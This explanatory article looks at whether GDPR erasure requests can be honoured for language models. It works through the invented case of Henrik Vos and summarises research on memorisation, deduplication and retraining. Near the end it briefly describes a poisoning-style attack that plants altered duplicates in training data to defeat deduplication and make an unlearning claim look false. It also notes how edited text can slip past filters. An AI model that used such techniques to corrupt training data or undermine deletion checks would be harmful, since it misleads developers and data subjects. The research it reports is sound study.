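# Can erasure requests be honoured when personal data is heavily duplicated in AI training data?

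## What does an erasure request ask of a language model?

The right to erasure, or right to be forgotten, lets a person demand that an organisation delete the personal data it holds about them. In the European Union, it comes from Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It is one of the data protection rights people exercise most often, according to *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national privacy authorities coordinate their work.

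To honour an erasure request in a customer database, someone finds the person's record and deletes it. A large language model, the software behind a chatbot, has no such record to delete. Its developer trained it on billions of documents, and thousands of them may contain the same fact about one person.

In an invented case, a court gave Henrik Vos, a private person, a suspended sentence in 2009 for a false insurance claim. A regional newspaper ran a short article that named him, and other sites repeated the story. Years later, a developer assembled a training dataset in which 2,000 documents mentioned his conviction. Vos now asks the developer to erase his data.

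### From web page to answer

Training starts with text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes repeated snapshots of the web. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, describes a dataset that combined 99 of these snapshots with curated sources. The developers removed about 17% of the documents as exact duplicates, which left 40.21 billion. Vos's 2,000 documents would make up about one in every 20 million documents in a dataset of that size.

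Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine what the model outputs, so that the right token becomes a little more likely next time. After enough rounds, the developer has a file of weights. This file does not store the documents as documents, and nobody can open it and find the part about Vos. There is no clean way to locate and delete one piece of information in a model's weights, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024).

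Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Models in the dark* that a model may fail to retain things it saw in training, and may also produce things it never saw, by inference or invention. So the model may be unable to repeat Vos's conviction even if he is in the dataset, and may still be able to state it after he is deleted from the dataset.

The chatbot that the public uses is a third thing, a system built around the weights. It may have an output filter, which blocks or changes some answers. It may also use retrieval, which fetches web pages or documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model. With retrieval on, the system can report Vos's conviction even if the weights hold no trace of it.

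### What Article 17 gives the person

The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Article 4 of the regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a page can hold Vos's personal data without printing his name.

The right is not absolute. It applies only if at least one of six grounds does:

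- the controller no longer needs the data for the purposes for which it collected or used it;
- the person withdraws the consent on which the processing rests, and no other legal ground supports it;
- the person objects under Article 21, and no overriding legitimate grounds stand in the way (an objection to direct marketing needs no such weighing);
- the controller has processed the data unlawfully;
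- EU or national law obliges the controller to erase it;
- the controller collected the data while offering an online service to a child.

Most of these grounds are little use to Vos. He can't withdraw consent because he never gave the developer any. He was an adult, and no law specifically requires this deletion. He could argue that the developer no longer needs the story now that training is over, but the developer will probably answer that it intends to train another model.

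That leaves the objection and the claim of unlawfulness. A developer that scraped the web without asking anyone will most likely rely on its "legitimate interests", one of the legal bases in Article 6. Article 21 lets people object to processing on that basis for reasons related to their particular situation. The controller must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. So Vos has to explain why a seventeen-year-old conviction harms him, and the developer must then show why it has to keep using the story. If it can't, the third ground in the list gives him a right to erasure.

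The argument that the processing was unlawful is less certain, though Vos has some basis for it. Article 10 allows the processing of data about criminal convictions only if an official authority controls it or EU or national law authorises it with safeguards. Whether any such law covers a developer's web scrape depends on the country.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists five exceptions to set against the six grounds: freedom of expression and information; a legal obligation or public task; public health; archiving in the public interest, research and statistics; and legal claims. Each exception protects processing only to the extent that it is necessary for the purpose in question. The newspaper that first printed the story has an obvious claim to the first exception, but the developer can't rely on the newspaper's claim. The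 developer is a different controller doing something different with the text, so it has to show that an exception covers its own processing.

Controllers often skip that step. In 2025, 32 authorities questioned organisations about erasure, and 764 organisations replied. The EDPB reports that more than a dozen of the authorities noted problems with the exceptions, and that some controllers treated an exception as automatic. Some online newspapers and similar outlets had cited freedom of expression to refuse requests but had no record of weighing it against the person's interests.

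The controller has one month to tell the person what it has done, and can extend this by two months for complex or numerous requests. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and tell the person about their right to complain to an authority or go to court.

Controllers also have two duties to inform others. Under Article 17(2), a controller that made the data public and now has to erase it must take reasonable steps, given available technology and cost, to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased. Under Article 19, a controller must report an erasure to everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and must name those recipients if the person asks.

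These provisions are meant to deal with copying. If the newspaper ever had to erase its story, it would have to make reasonable efforts to alert those who had copied it, possibly including AI developers, though it is hard to see how a regional newspaper would know which developers had scraped its site. The same difficulty arises when developers pass models to other companies, which adapt them and pass them on again. Graßhoff and colleagues note that these companies typically know little about anyone more than one step away in the chain. Whether handing over a model's weights counts as disclosing personal data at all depends on how regulators apply the GDPR to models, and they have not always agreed on this.

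### Three things that "erased" can mean

Suppose the developer replies to Vos, "We have erased your data." This could mean that it has deleted the texts about him from its dataset, that those texts no longer influence the weights, or that the system no longer states the fact when someone asks. Vos probably assumes all three. Bogen and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and lawyers, distinguish removing data from suppressing outputs and warn that neither can substitute for the other.

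Deleting the texts is the easiest to do, but it doesn't change a model that the developer has already trained. The dataset loses 2,000 documents, and the chatbot answers as it did before. Conversely, a developer can leave Vos's documents out of its next training run but keep the originals in an archive. The new weights are then not derived from those documents, although the company still holds them.

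An output filter stops the system from mentioning Vos's conviction but leaves the texts and the weights unchanged. It can even conflict with deletion, because the operator may need to keep Vos's name and some description of the conviction on file so that the filter can recognise what to block. Bogen and colleagues also describe this tension.

Suppose the developer accepts the expense of training a new model from scratch without any of the 2,000 documents. The documents then have no influence on the model. A system with retrieval can still find the newspaper's page, which remains online, and summarise it for anyone who asks. Even without retrieval, a model can infer personal information. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who types in some public details about a person whose data the developer has removed. The model combines these with patterns it learned from similar people and produces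 a correct statement about that person's health.

A model can still reproduce a passage after the developer deletes it from the training data and retrains. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in models of up to 2.8 billion weights. The researchers counted a 50-token passage as memorised if a model, given the first 25 tokens of a training document, produced the next 25 exactly. They deleted every exact occurrence of the memorised passages from the dataset and trained again from scratch. The retrained model still completed about 40% of them word for word. When the researchers also deleted text that shared only a shorter run of tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%.

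Part of the 40% comes from sequences that a model can work out unaided, such as counting, and a model can't work out a stranger's conviction that way. But part of it comes from near-duplicates that the exact filter missed, and a widely copied news story leaves many of those. The test also counted only word-for-word completions, so it would have missed a paraphrase of the same story. The 1% therefore doesn't guarantee that a fact won't appear in a model's output.

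### Four kinds of copy

For Vos's purposes a copy is any training text that carries the fact, whatever its wording. His 2,000 documents divide like this:

| Kind of copy | Documents | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1,200 | The newspaper's story word for word, on its own site, on sites that reprinted it, and in repeated snapshots of the same pages |
| Edited | 500 | The same story with a new headline, a missing last paragraph or a corrected date |
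| Restated | 250 | A blog or forum post that reports the conviction in other words |
| Implied | 50 | A post about an unnamed rowing club treasurer with a suspended sentence, which points to Vos once another page says who the treasurer was |

An exact copy here means that the story is identical, though the menus, adverts and reader comments around it may differ. Those differences are one way for 1,200 copies to survive a clean-up that compares whole documents. Exact copies are also the only kind that anyone can count with confidence. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) explains that for two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, a public index returns the number of times any given sentence appears in the training data. This is possible only if developers publish their data, and without such an index Vos would have to take a developer's word for the number.

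Edited copies pose the same legal and practical problem as exact ones. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) treats near-duplicates as functionally part of the training data, because the model has been trained on the content despite the small differences. If a developer deletes only the exact text and reports that the story is no longer in its dataset, a model trained on that dataset can still learn the story from the edited copies.

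Tools that compare wording fail on restated copies. The usual method, MinHash, estimates how much two texts overlap in their short runs of words or characters. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which presents a system for checking factual claims, used MinHash to remove duplicate claims at an overlap threshold of 0.7 and found that it caught light edits but missed paraphrases. It added a second pass that compared meaning, by turning each claim into a list of numbers and measuring how closely the lists point in the same direction. This works better on paraphrases, but similarity in meaning is a matter of degree, so somebody has to choose the cut-off. A cut-off low enough to catch every retelling of Vos's conviction will also catch accounts of other people's insurance frauds.

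Some copies of personal data are only implied. Bogen and colleagues distinguish observed information, which a training text contains, from latent information, which a model can derive from several texts together. If one text says that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, though neither text states it. In Vos's case, the post about the treasurer names nobody and the club's old committee list is harmless by itself, so it isn't obvious which of the two a developer should delete.

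### One page or one person

A request about a web page includes the page's address. Search engines have handled such requests for years. If the request succeeds, the engine stops showing the link in results for the person's name, but the page stays online. If Vos sent the developer the address of the newspaper's story and asked for it to be deleted, the developer could find the document, delete it and truthfully say so. The dataset would still hold 1,999 other documents that state or imply the same fact. Deleting all the exact copies would leave 800, deleting the edited copies as well would leave 300, and deleting every restatement, if the developer could find them all, would leave the 50 that only imply the fact.

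A request about the person has no such limit. It covers any information relating to Vos, and the developer has to work out what that is. Jensen notes in *Data Subject Rights and Machine Learning Models* that this takes more than a text search for someone's name. Such a search misses the forum post that calls him "the treasurer", and it turns up another Henrik Vos, a dentist who wants people to be able to find his practice. Even some ordinary companies in the EDPB's survey could not locate all of a person's data in their own systems, and one assumed that emails didn't count.

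Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a developer can decline to act on an erasure request if it demonstrates that it cannot tell whose data it holds, unless the person supplies additional information that makes identification possible. So Vos would do well to send the town, the year, the newspaper's name and any links he has. These details help less with pages he has never seen than with those he knows about.

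The developer also has to decide how much to remove. Bogen and colleagues discuss someone who wants images of themselves removed. The developer could delete only the pictures that show that person alone, or also family photos, or even any photo with them in the background. Text raises the same difficulty. One of the documents mentioning Vos might be a long round-up of court cases that covers nine other defendants. Vos also may not want everything about himself removed. He may be happy for a model to be trained on the fact that he restores old boats, but a developer that deleted every page mentioning him would remove that fact along with the conviction.

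Finally, the newspaper is a separate controller and may lawfully keep its story online after the developer has agreed to erase Vos's data. The next crawl will then collect the page again, and the developer can leave the page out only if it has kept a record of who Vos is and what he wanted removed.

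## How do repeated copies change what a model knows about a person?

Two thousand documents about Vos's conviction don't teach a model 2,000 times as much as one document. How much each copy adds depends on its wording, the sizes of the model and the rest of the dataset, and how someone later phrases the question.

### What each copy does to the weights

Suppose a document contains the words "Henrik Vos received a suspended sentence". Each time the model trains on it, "suspended" becomes a little more likely to follow "Henrik Vos received a". With the usual training objective, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This factor is 0.99 when p is 0.01, but only 0.1 when p is 0.9. The first copies therefore push hardest, and once the model has learned the association, later copies mostly maintain it.

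The association has to be reinforced because training on other documents changes the same weights. In a dataset of 40 billion documents, about 20 million others separate one of Vos's from the next on average, and some of them will undo part of what the last copy did. The next copy reinforces the association, which doesn't happen for a fact that appears only once.

Copies with different wording reinforce each other only if they push the weights in similar directions. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*. They took 1,000 web texts, made altered versions of each, some with words missing and some in Chinese, French or German, and compared the weight changes that each text and its altered version would cause. In small models, the direction depended mostly on surface features such as language or capital letters. In more capable models, a text and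 its translation pushed the weights in much more similar directions than two unrelated texts did. If that holds for retellings too, a forum post retelling the newspaper's story about Vos acts more like another copy of that story as models improve. The experiment did not test what a model could later recall about anyone.

Varied wording probably also makes the fact easier to retrieve. If the newspaper's story is the only source in the training data, the model is trained to predict "suspended" only after that reporter's sentences, which users are unlikely to type. Blog and forum posts put Vos's name next to the conviction in other sentences, which a user's question is more likely to resemble.

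### Experiments with repeated text

Early studies relied on the repetition already in existing datasets. Katherine Lee and colleagues showed in 2021 that deleting exact repeated passages before training cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold, according to *Merlin* (2026). In 2022 Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found a strong relationship between how often a passage occurs in the training data and how often the model generates it, according to *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026).

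Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that the share of passages the GPT-Neo models memorised rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data. Going from 5 copies to 50 added about as many percentage points as going from 50 to 500. The researchers prompted the models with the openings of passages from the Pile, the public dataset they were trained on, and counted a passage as memorised if the model produced its last 50 tokens exactly. They sampled 1,000 passages for each level of repetition, from 2 copies up to about 900.

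Memorisation also rose with model size and prompt length. A model ten times larger memorised 19 percentage points more of the sample. The largest model, with 6 billion weights, completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token one. These percentages are high because the sample was deliberately weighted towards repeated text. Good guessing explains only a little of them. GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset, completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

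Carlini and colleagues also tested models that Lee's team had trained on deduplicated data. For passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, deduplication cut the share that the models memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. It didn't help with passages that occurred more than about 100 times, so it may not help Vos, whose story occurs 1,200 times word for word.

A weakness of such studies is that text repeated 500 times on the web tends to be unusual, such as licences and page footers, and some of it may be easy to memorise for other reasons. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by setting the number of copies themselves. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The texts they inserted into the training data included the opening sentences of real European Court of Human Rights cases and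 fictional biographies with details such as a birthplace, university, occupation and email address. They chose at random whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so they could separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the text's other features.

One of their tests measured whether an outsider could tell inserted biographies from unused ones by how well the model predicted them. A score of 0.5 is a coin toss and 1.0 is perfect. For the models trained on 500 billion tokens, the scores were:

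| Copies in training | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy left almost no detectable trace. At 16 copies, the trace was clear in the larger model but still fairly faint in the smaller one.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether they could extract the facts. When the prompt supplied most of a biography and left one fact missing, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens identified that fact nearly 100% of the time after only 16 copies. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave just the person's name, so a model that fails to give a fact under one prompt may still have memorised it. The model produced email addresses under every form of prompt, but it could complete a long random ID number only from the full biography, not from the name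 alone.

With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens also memorised less than those trained on 100 billion. The researchers concluded that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole dataset. Timing mattered too. Memorisation of texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while texts that appeared only in the last quarter were memorised better than texts spread over the whole run. A news story that recurs in many snapshots of the web normally appears throughout training, so the model has little opportunity to forget it.

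Noor and colleagues studied fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They inserted the same 50 email addresses and phone numbers into the data for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, varying the number of copies, and then gave the model the text that came before each one. It produced none of them after one copy, 36% after 5, 90% after 10 and 98% after 50. In a wider test, 10 copies were enough for Llama-3.2-1B to reveal 64% of the items, while Gemma-3-1B revealed almost none at 10 and 62% at 50, so no single safe number of copies holds for every model. These counts don't apply to Vos's case, because each copy is a far larger share of a fine-tuning dataset than of a web crawl, but models probably differ there too.

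A developer can also cap how far any single training example moves the weights and add random noise to the updates. This technique, called differentially private training, reduced the number of recovered items to zero in all four models that Noor and colleagues tested, even at 50 copies. But with this technique, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 86.5% to 73.8%. Carlini and colleagues had also warned that such training doesn't prevent memorisation of heavily duplicated data, and 50 copies is far fewer than 2,000.

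### How much an edited copy counts

A developer that deletes exact duplicates leaves edited copies in place. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such copies contribute to memorisation by further training four small models on artificial 100-token passages and altered copies of them. They expressed the result as a ratio, ρ, which is 0.6 if ten altered copies strengthen a model's memory of the original passage as much as six exact copies would.

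| Change to the copy | Value of ρ (exact copy = 1) |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Half of tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by another language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

The paraphrases that contributed most to memorisation were those that kept the most of the original wording. Shilov and colleagues concluded that the models mainly memorised overlapping words and that shared meaning played a small part, though they caution that larger models trained from scratch may behave differently.

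The exchange rates give a rough estimate for Vos. His 1,200 exact copies count in full. The 500 edited ones, at 0.6 each, count as another 300, and the 250 restated ones, at 0.13 to 0.34 each, count as between 33 and 85. If the developer removes all the exact copies but one, it deletes 1,199 documents, but the model still trains on the equivalent of roughly 330 to 390 copies. This estimate is unreliable because it assumes that rates for short passages apply to whole articles, but it suggests why deduplication stops helping for text that appears very often on the web.

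Real datasets also contain many near-copies. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a public dataset whose makers had already removed near-identical documents, for passages that still occurred about 1,000 times. From a scan of 5% of the dataset, they estimated that each passage had, on average, about 4,000 further near-copies within 14 edits. Some developers go further than SlimPajama's makers and delete every repeated run of 50 tokens. That would catch many of Vos's edited copies, since a new headline leaves the rest of the story intact. In SlimPajama, however, about 2,500 near-copies per passage, each within 20 edits, would have survived it.

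The older results may also understate how often passages were repeated, because they left out near-copies. In an earlier paper, *Mosaic Memory* (2024), the same three researchers found that almost 30% of the repeated passages in the Pile had at least one near-copy that differed by no more than four tokens, and that a tenth had as many near-copies as exact ones. Carlini and colleagues counted exact repeats in the same dataset, so some passages they listed at ten copies may have had twenty, counting near-copies.

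### Reciting the story and knowing the fact

Most of these experiments tested whether a model could reproduce a text. Vos has more reason to worry about whether a model can state the fact of his conviction in any wording. A model might be able to complete the newspaper's third paragraph or answer a question about him, and it might have either ability without the other. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between memorising short facts, which a model must do to answer questions about the world, and reproducing long passages, which is a separate behaviour.

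Repetition strengthens a model's factual recall, which depends strongly on how often a fact appears in the training data, according to a 2023 study by Kandpal and colleagues cited in *LLM-Metrics* (2026). *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, reports that the memorisation effect is especially strong when models answer factual questions, and that it grows with model size.

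The effect of varying the wording across copies depends on how the model is tested. Wei and colleagues trained another pair of models in which every copy of a biography was a different paraphrase. In the easiest test, where the 8-billion-parameter model saw the rest of the biography and chose the missing fact from a list, accuracy was 89%, against 100% for the model trained on identical copies. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on identical copies, at least for biographies with many copies. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases could not write out the facts at all.

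This mostly doesn't contradict Shilov and colleagues' finding that paraphrases add little to memorisation, because they measured memory for the original wording, which a model learns poorly from paraphrases. Model size may also matter, since their models were all small. There is also reason to expect more retellings in the training data of larger models. Kazdan and colleagues compared 192 million web documents by meaning and found that, as a dataset grows very large, close matches become more common than one would predict from smaller samples.

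So deduplication reduces word-for-word recitation more than it reduces what a model knows. Lee's tenfold reduction and the drop from 3.6% to 1.2% both refer to word-for-word output, and even that benefit varies. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Pythia models trained on deduplicated data memorised only slightly less than those trained on the original data, perhaps because they went through their smaller dataset one and a half times. A developer that kept one copy of each distinct text about Vos could cut the 1,700 exact and edited copies to a handful, but all 250 retellings would remain. Judging by the Hubble paraphrases, those retellings do the most to help a large model answer a question about him.

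The 50 documents that only imply the conviction probably add little by themselves. Wei and colleagues added chats to the training data in which a user's remarks hinted at a personal description that never appeared in the data. When given the username, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the right description out of ten hardly more often than chance, but when given the description, it picked the right username 34% of the time after 64 copies, compared with 10% for guessing.

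### What models know about real people

Copies are harder to count in real people's data than in fictional biographies. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested whether Pythia models could reproduce 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from the Pile when given the text that came before each one. The model with 6.9 billion weights reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and one with 160 million reproduced 2.7%. The larger model got about 20% of the email addresses right and under 5% of the phone numbers. The researchers didn't sort the results by number of copies, so repetition may explain some of the gap between email addresses and phone numbers.

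In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) came closer to Vos's question by testing what models associate with a name. The study introduced WikiMem, a set of test sentences about people that was built from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. Staufer picked 100 people with a high web presence and 100 with a low one, based on the readership, length and number of languages of their Wikipedia pages. Staufer then tested 15 models on five facts about each person: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship.

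Staufer tested each fact in 11 differently worded sentences, such as "Jane's profession is biologist", and compared the probability the model gave the true value with the probabilities it gave 100 false ones. A model can often guess a nationality from a surname, so Staufer subtracted what the model would predict for an unspecified person and for people with similar-looking names. Under the main, strict measure, a fact counted only if the true value ranked first in every wording.

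For Llama 3.1-8B, the memorisation rate was 38.8% for the well-known group and 22.4% for the lesser-known one, and every model had a higher rate for the well-known group. Counting a fact as known if any one wording succeeded raised that group's rate above 80%. A person making an erasure request would surely prefer this looser definition, since a single successful question is enough to expose the fact.

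Model size had a less simple effect than in the experiments on repeated text. Very small models got few facts right, but beyond a certain size the number stopped rising. For lesser-known people, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 18.7%, below the 8-billion-parameter one. The margin by which the true answer beat the false ones kept growing, so larger models seemed to hold about as many facts with more certainty. One model, Mistral-Small-24B, got none of the five facts right for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people, and Staufer suggests that its developer may have filtered or deduplicated the training data.

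Adding other true facts to the prompt lowered the scores in WikiMem, but in Hubble the model did better when the prompt contained more of a biography. The most likely explanation is that the Hubble prompts repeated the training text, while the WikiMem prompts listed facts in an order the model had probably never seen. For Vos, this would mean that a user who pastes in the newspaper's opening paragraph is a greater danger than one who knows a lot about him.

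Web presence in WikiMem is only a stand-in for the number of copies. Even the people in its lesser-known group had Wikidata entries, whereas Vos does not have one.

### Vos at 1, 10 and 2,000 copies

If the training data contains only one copy, the model will most likely be unable to reproduce any information about the conviction. Even the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model, which trained on far less text than a commercial model does, retained almost nothing of a biography that appeared once in its data. The prediction could still be wrong if the developer trains on the data several times, since the model then processes the same document repeatedly, or if the document appears near the end of training.

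The effect of ten copies is harder to predict. In fine-tuning, ten copies produced anything from almost no recall to 88%, depending on the model, but a web-scale dataset dilutes them much more. Wei and colleagues put the training data of Meta's Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens, 150 times the size of their own dataset. If only relative frequency mattered, ten copies in Llama 3's data would be like a fifteenth of a copy in theirs. The model probably wouldn't mention the conviction when someone asks about Vos by name, but Carlini and colleagues found some memorisation after only a few repeats, so the developer couldn't promise that.

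By the same conversion, 2,000 copies in 15 trillion tokens are like 13 in 100 billion. That is close to 16 copies, the level at which the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model could supply almost any missing fact when given the rest of a biography, but did much worse when given only the name. So if a user pastes in the start of the newspaper's story, the model will probably continue with the conviction. It is much less certain that the question "Who is Henrik Vos?" would bring it up on its own. The conversion may well understate the risk, because larger models memorise from fewer copies and because 250 of Vos's documents retell the story in other words. It also extrapolates a long way, from a comparison of two datasets that differed fivefold in size to a 150-fold difference.

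The Hubble biographies stop at 256 copies and the passages from the Pile at about 900, so the evidence doesn't extend to higher counts. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) notes that memorisation in a model's main training run has proven hard to forecast, even from smaller models. A developer therefore can't settle the matter with a small trial run. The Hubble and Pile experiments also don't deal with two people who share a name. Pages about Henrik Vos the dentist might weaken the link between the name and the conviction, or the model might attribute the conviction to the dentist.

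## Can a developer remove every copy and train again?

Suppose the developer accepts Vos's objection and decides to remove all 2,000 documents and train a new model. It would search the dataset for his name and other identifiers, use hashing to find near-copies, and use a classifier to find retellings. It would then keep the pages about other people called Henrik Vos, delete the rest, and retrain, but each of these steps can fail.

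### Finding the documents

A search for "Henrik Vos" is fast once the developer has indexed the dataset, but it finds only pages with that exact spelling. It misses pages that misspell his name, call him "H. Vos", or say only "Mr Vos" because the text-extraction software dropped the headline. His address or email would identify him more reliably, but news stories rarely print either. Bogen and colleagues point out that training documents, unlike customer accounts, usually have no label showing whose data they contain, so the developer must rely on the text alone.

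Searching for the newspaper's story itself works better. AI developers already run similar searches to try to remove benchmark questions from their training data, because a model that has seen the questions gets an inflated score. Their experience gives some idea of how reliably anyone can find known content in a web-scale dataset. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper from a team that builds open models, describes indexing every run of eight tokens in the test questions and looking for those runs in each training document. Rare runs count for more than common ones. The paper acknowledges that this method misses questions that have been paraphrased or translated.

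Some of these tools also have rules that would keep a widely copied story in the data. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a dataset of web text machine-translated across 36 languages, cleaned some of its English source documents with a tool that deleted a matching document only if the matched words occurred fewer than 10 times in the whole dataset. This rule makes sense for test questions, since a phrase that appears everywhere is probably ordinary language, but it would leave all 1,200 exact copies of the story about Vos in place.

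Finding near-copies requires a looser comparison than exact matching. MinHash estimates what fraction of the distinct word sequences in two documents appear in both, and developers often require a high value, such as 0.8, to treat the documents as duplicates. If a 1,500-word page of local news contains an entire 300-word story, that fraction is at most about 0.2, well below the threshold. The developer would do better to measure what fraction of the story appears on the page.

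Edited copies can also escape removal. Shilov and colleagues found that changing four evenly spaced tokens in a 100-token passage was enough to get it past a filter that deletes repeated runs of 50 tokens. They chose those positions to evade the filter, though, and a newspaper's corrections won't be placed with that aim.

Of the copies that a search can find at all, restated ones are the hardest to find. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded versions of programming problems in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their data. They then ran cleaning methods described by several AI companies on the reworded versions they had confirmed. For one benchmark, the best single method removed 6.5% of these versions, and all the methods together removed 10.9%. For a second benchmark,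 all the methods together removed 0.6%. MinHash, even combined with a search for shared runs of 13 words, removed almost none.

Spiesberger and colleagues found the reworded problems by comparing meaning. They took candidates from the 0.1% of training texts closest to each problem and used a language model to check whether each candidate matched. The model correctly identified at least 96% of the pairs that the researchers had labelled as equivalent, but missed 16.5% of looser matches in one test and 30.4% in the other. Texts outside the closest 0.1% were never checked. A passing remark about Vos in a long forum thread might well be among them, since most of the thread is about something else.

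The judge also accepted up to 5.5% of non-matching pairs as matches. If a search for Vos's conviction produced 100,000 candidate pages about insurance fraud, a developer relying on a judge with a similar error rate could delete 5,500 pages about other people.

Computation is less of a problem at this stage. Preparing 260 gigabytes of text for comparison by meaning took Spiesberger and colleagues about two days on eight high-end chips. They had sampled only 1% of the data for Olmo 3's main training run, so a complete search would take far more computation, but a developer would have to prepare the dataset only once and could reuse the result for every later request. The error rates are harder to reduce. They may be somewhat lower for text about people than for programming problems, because a retelling of a conviction usually keeps the name and the town.

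The developer also has to use the town, age or occupation on each page to decide whether it concerns the Henrik Vos who made the request or the other Henrik Vos, a dentist. Some pages have none of these details, such as one that reads "Henrik Vos came third in the regatta." If the developer deletes only the pages it is sure about, some of the requester's will stay. If it deletes every doubtful page, it removes information about the dentist, who made no request. To decide well, it would need to know a good deal about both men, so it would have to compile a file on the requester in order to delete his data.

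### What the search leaves behind

Suppose the search catches 99% of the exact copies, 90% of the edited ones, 60% of the restated ones and none of the passages that only imply the conviction. These rates are assumptions, though the 60% is not pessimistic given Spiesberger and colleagues' results.

| Kind of copy | Before | Assumed catch rate | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1,200 | 99% | 12 |
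| Edited | 500 | 90% | 50 |
| Restated | 250 | 60% | 100 |
| Implied | 50 | 0% | 50 |
| Total | 2,000 | 89% | 212 |

The developer has deleted 1,788 documents and 212 remain. Improving the search for exact copies could remove at most 12 more. Raising the catch rate for restated copies from 60% to 80% would remove 50 more. If the developer had relied on matching words and caught only 11% of the restated copies, about 335 documents would remain.

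Software that detects most personal data can still miss a lot of it in a large dataset. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion web images with captions. CommonPool's creators had used software to detect and blur faces, and in their own test it found about 90% of them. Hong and colleagues estimated that it had missed real faces in at least 100 million images.

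A model's chance of learning the conviction from 212 documents depends on how much other data it trains on. In a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, they are about as frequent as 1.4 copies in the 100-billion-token Hubble experiment, too few for the model to retain much. In a dataset of 1 trillion tokens, they are equivalent to about 21 copies, enough for the larger Hubble model to complete a biography with one fact missing. These conversions are rough, but they suggest that the same clean-up could work well for a developer with a very large dataset and fail for one with a smaller dataset. In the first case, it would probably make a real difference to Vos, though it falls well short of what he asked for.

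A developer could also do all this in good faith and still look dishonest. In *Data Duplication*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe an attack in which someone plants duplicates of existing training data, asks the model's owner to remove them, and then shows that their influence remains. Even if the owner retrains from scratch, the new model learns the same thing from the original data, which is still in the dataset. The attacker can also alter the duplicates so that deduplication software doesn't recognise them. Vos could see the same result without any attack, because copies of his data are already on the web. If the developer tells him it has deleted his data and the new model's output then mentions the suspended sentence, he has good reason to think the developer lied.

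### Deleting and retraining

The developer has to decide whether to delete whole documents, including the round-up that also covers nine other defendants, or only the passages about Vos. Editing a passage can be more precise, but replacing "Henrik Vos" with "a local man" still leaves an indirect reference to him if the town, the date and the rowing club remain.

Deleting data and retraining is also possible only if the developer still holds the training data when the request arrives, as Shrishak points out in *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, a report that the EDPB commissioned from an outside expert. A developer that protects privacy by discarding its dataset after training therefore loses the most thorough way to honour erasure requests. A developer that keeps the data needs to make the same deletions in backups, filtered versions and tokenised files, or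 the next team to use one of them will reintroduce the story.

Researchers judge other methods of unlearning against retraining. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives a formal definition of unlearning. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the documents, so two runs on the same data produce different weights, and the definition therefore compares probabilities. A method achieves unlearning if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without the deleted data would. Retraining from scratch meets this definition because the deleted documents never enter the new run.

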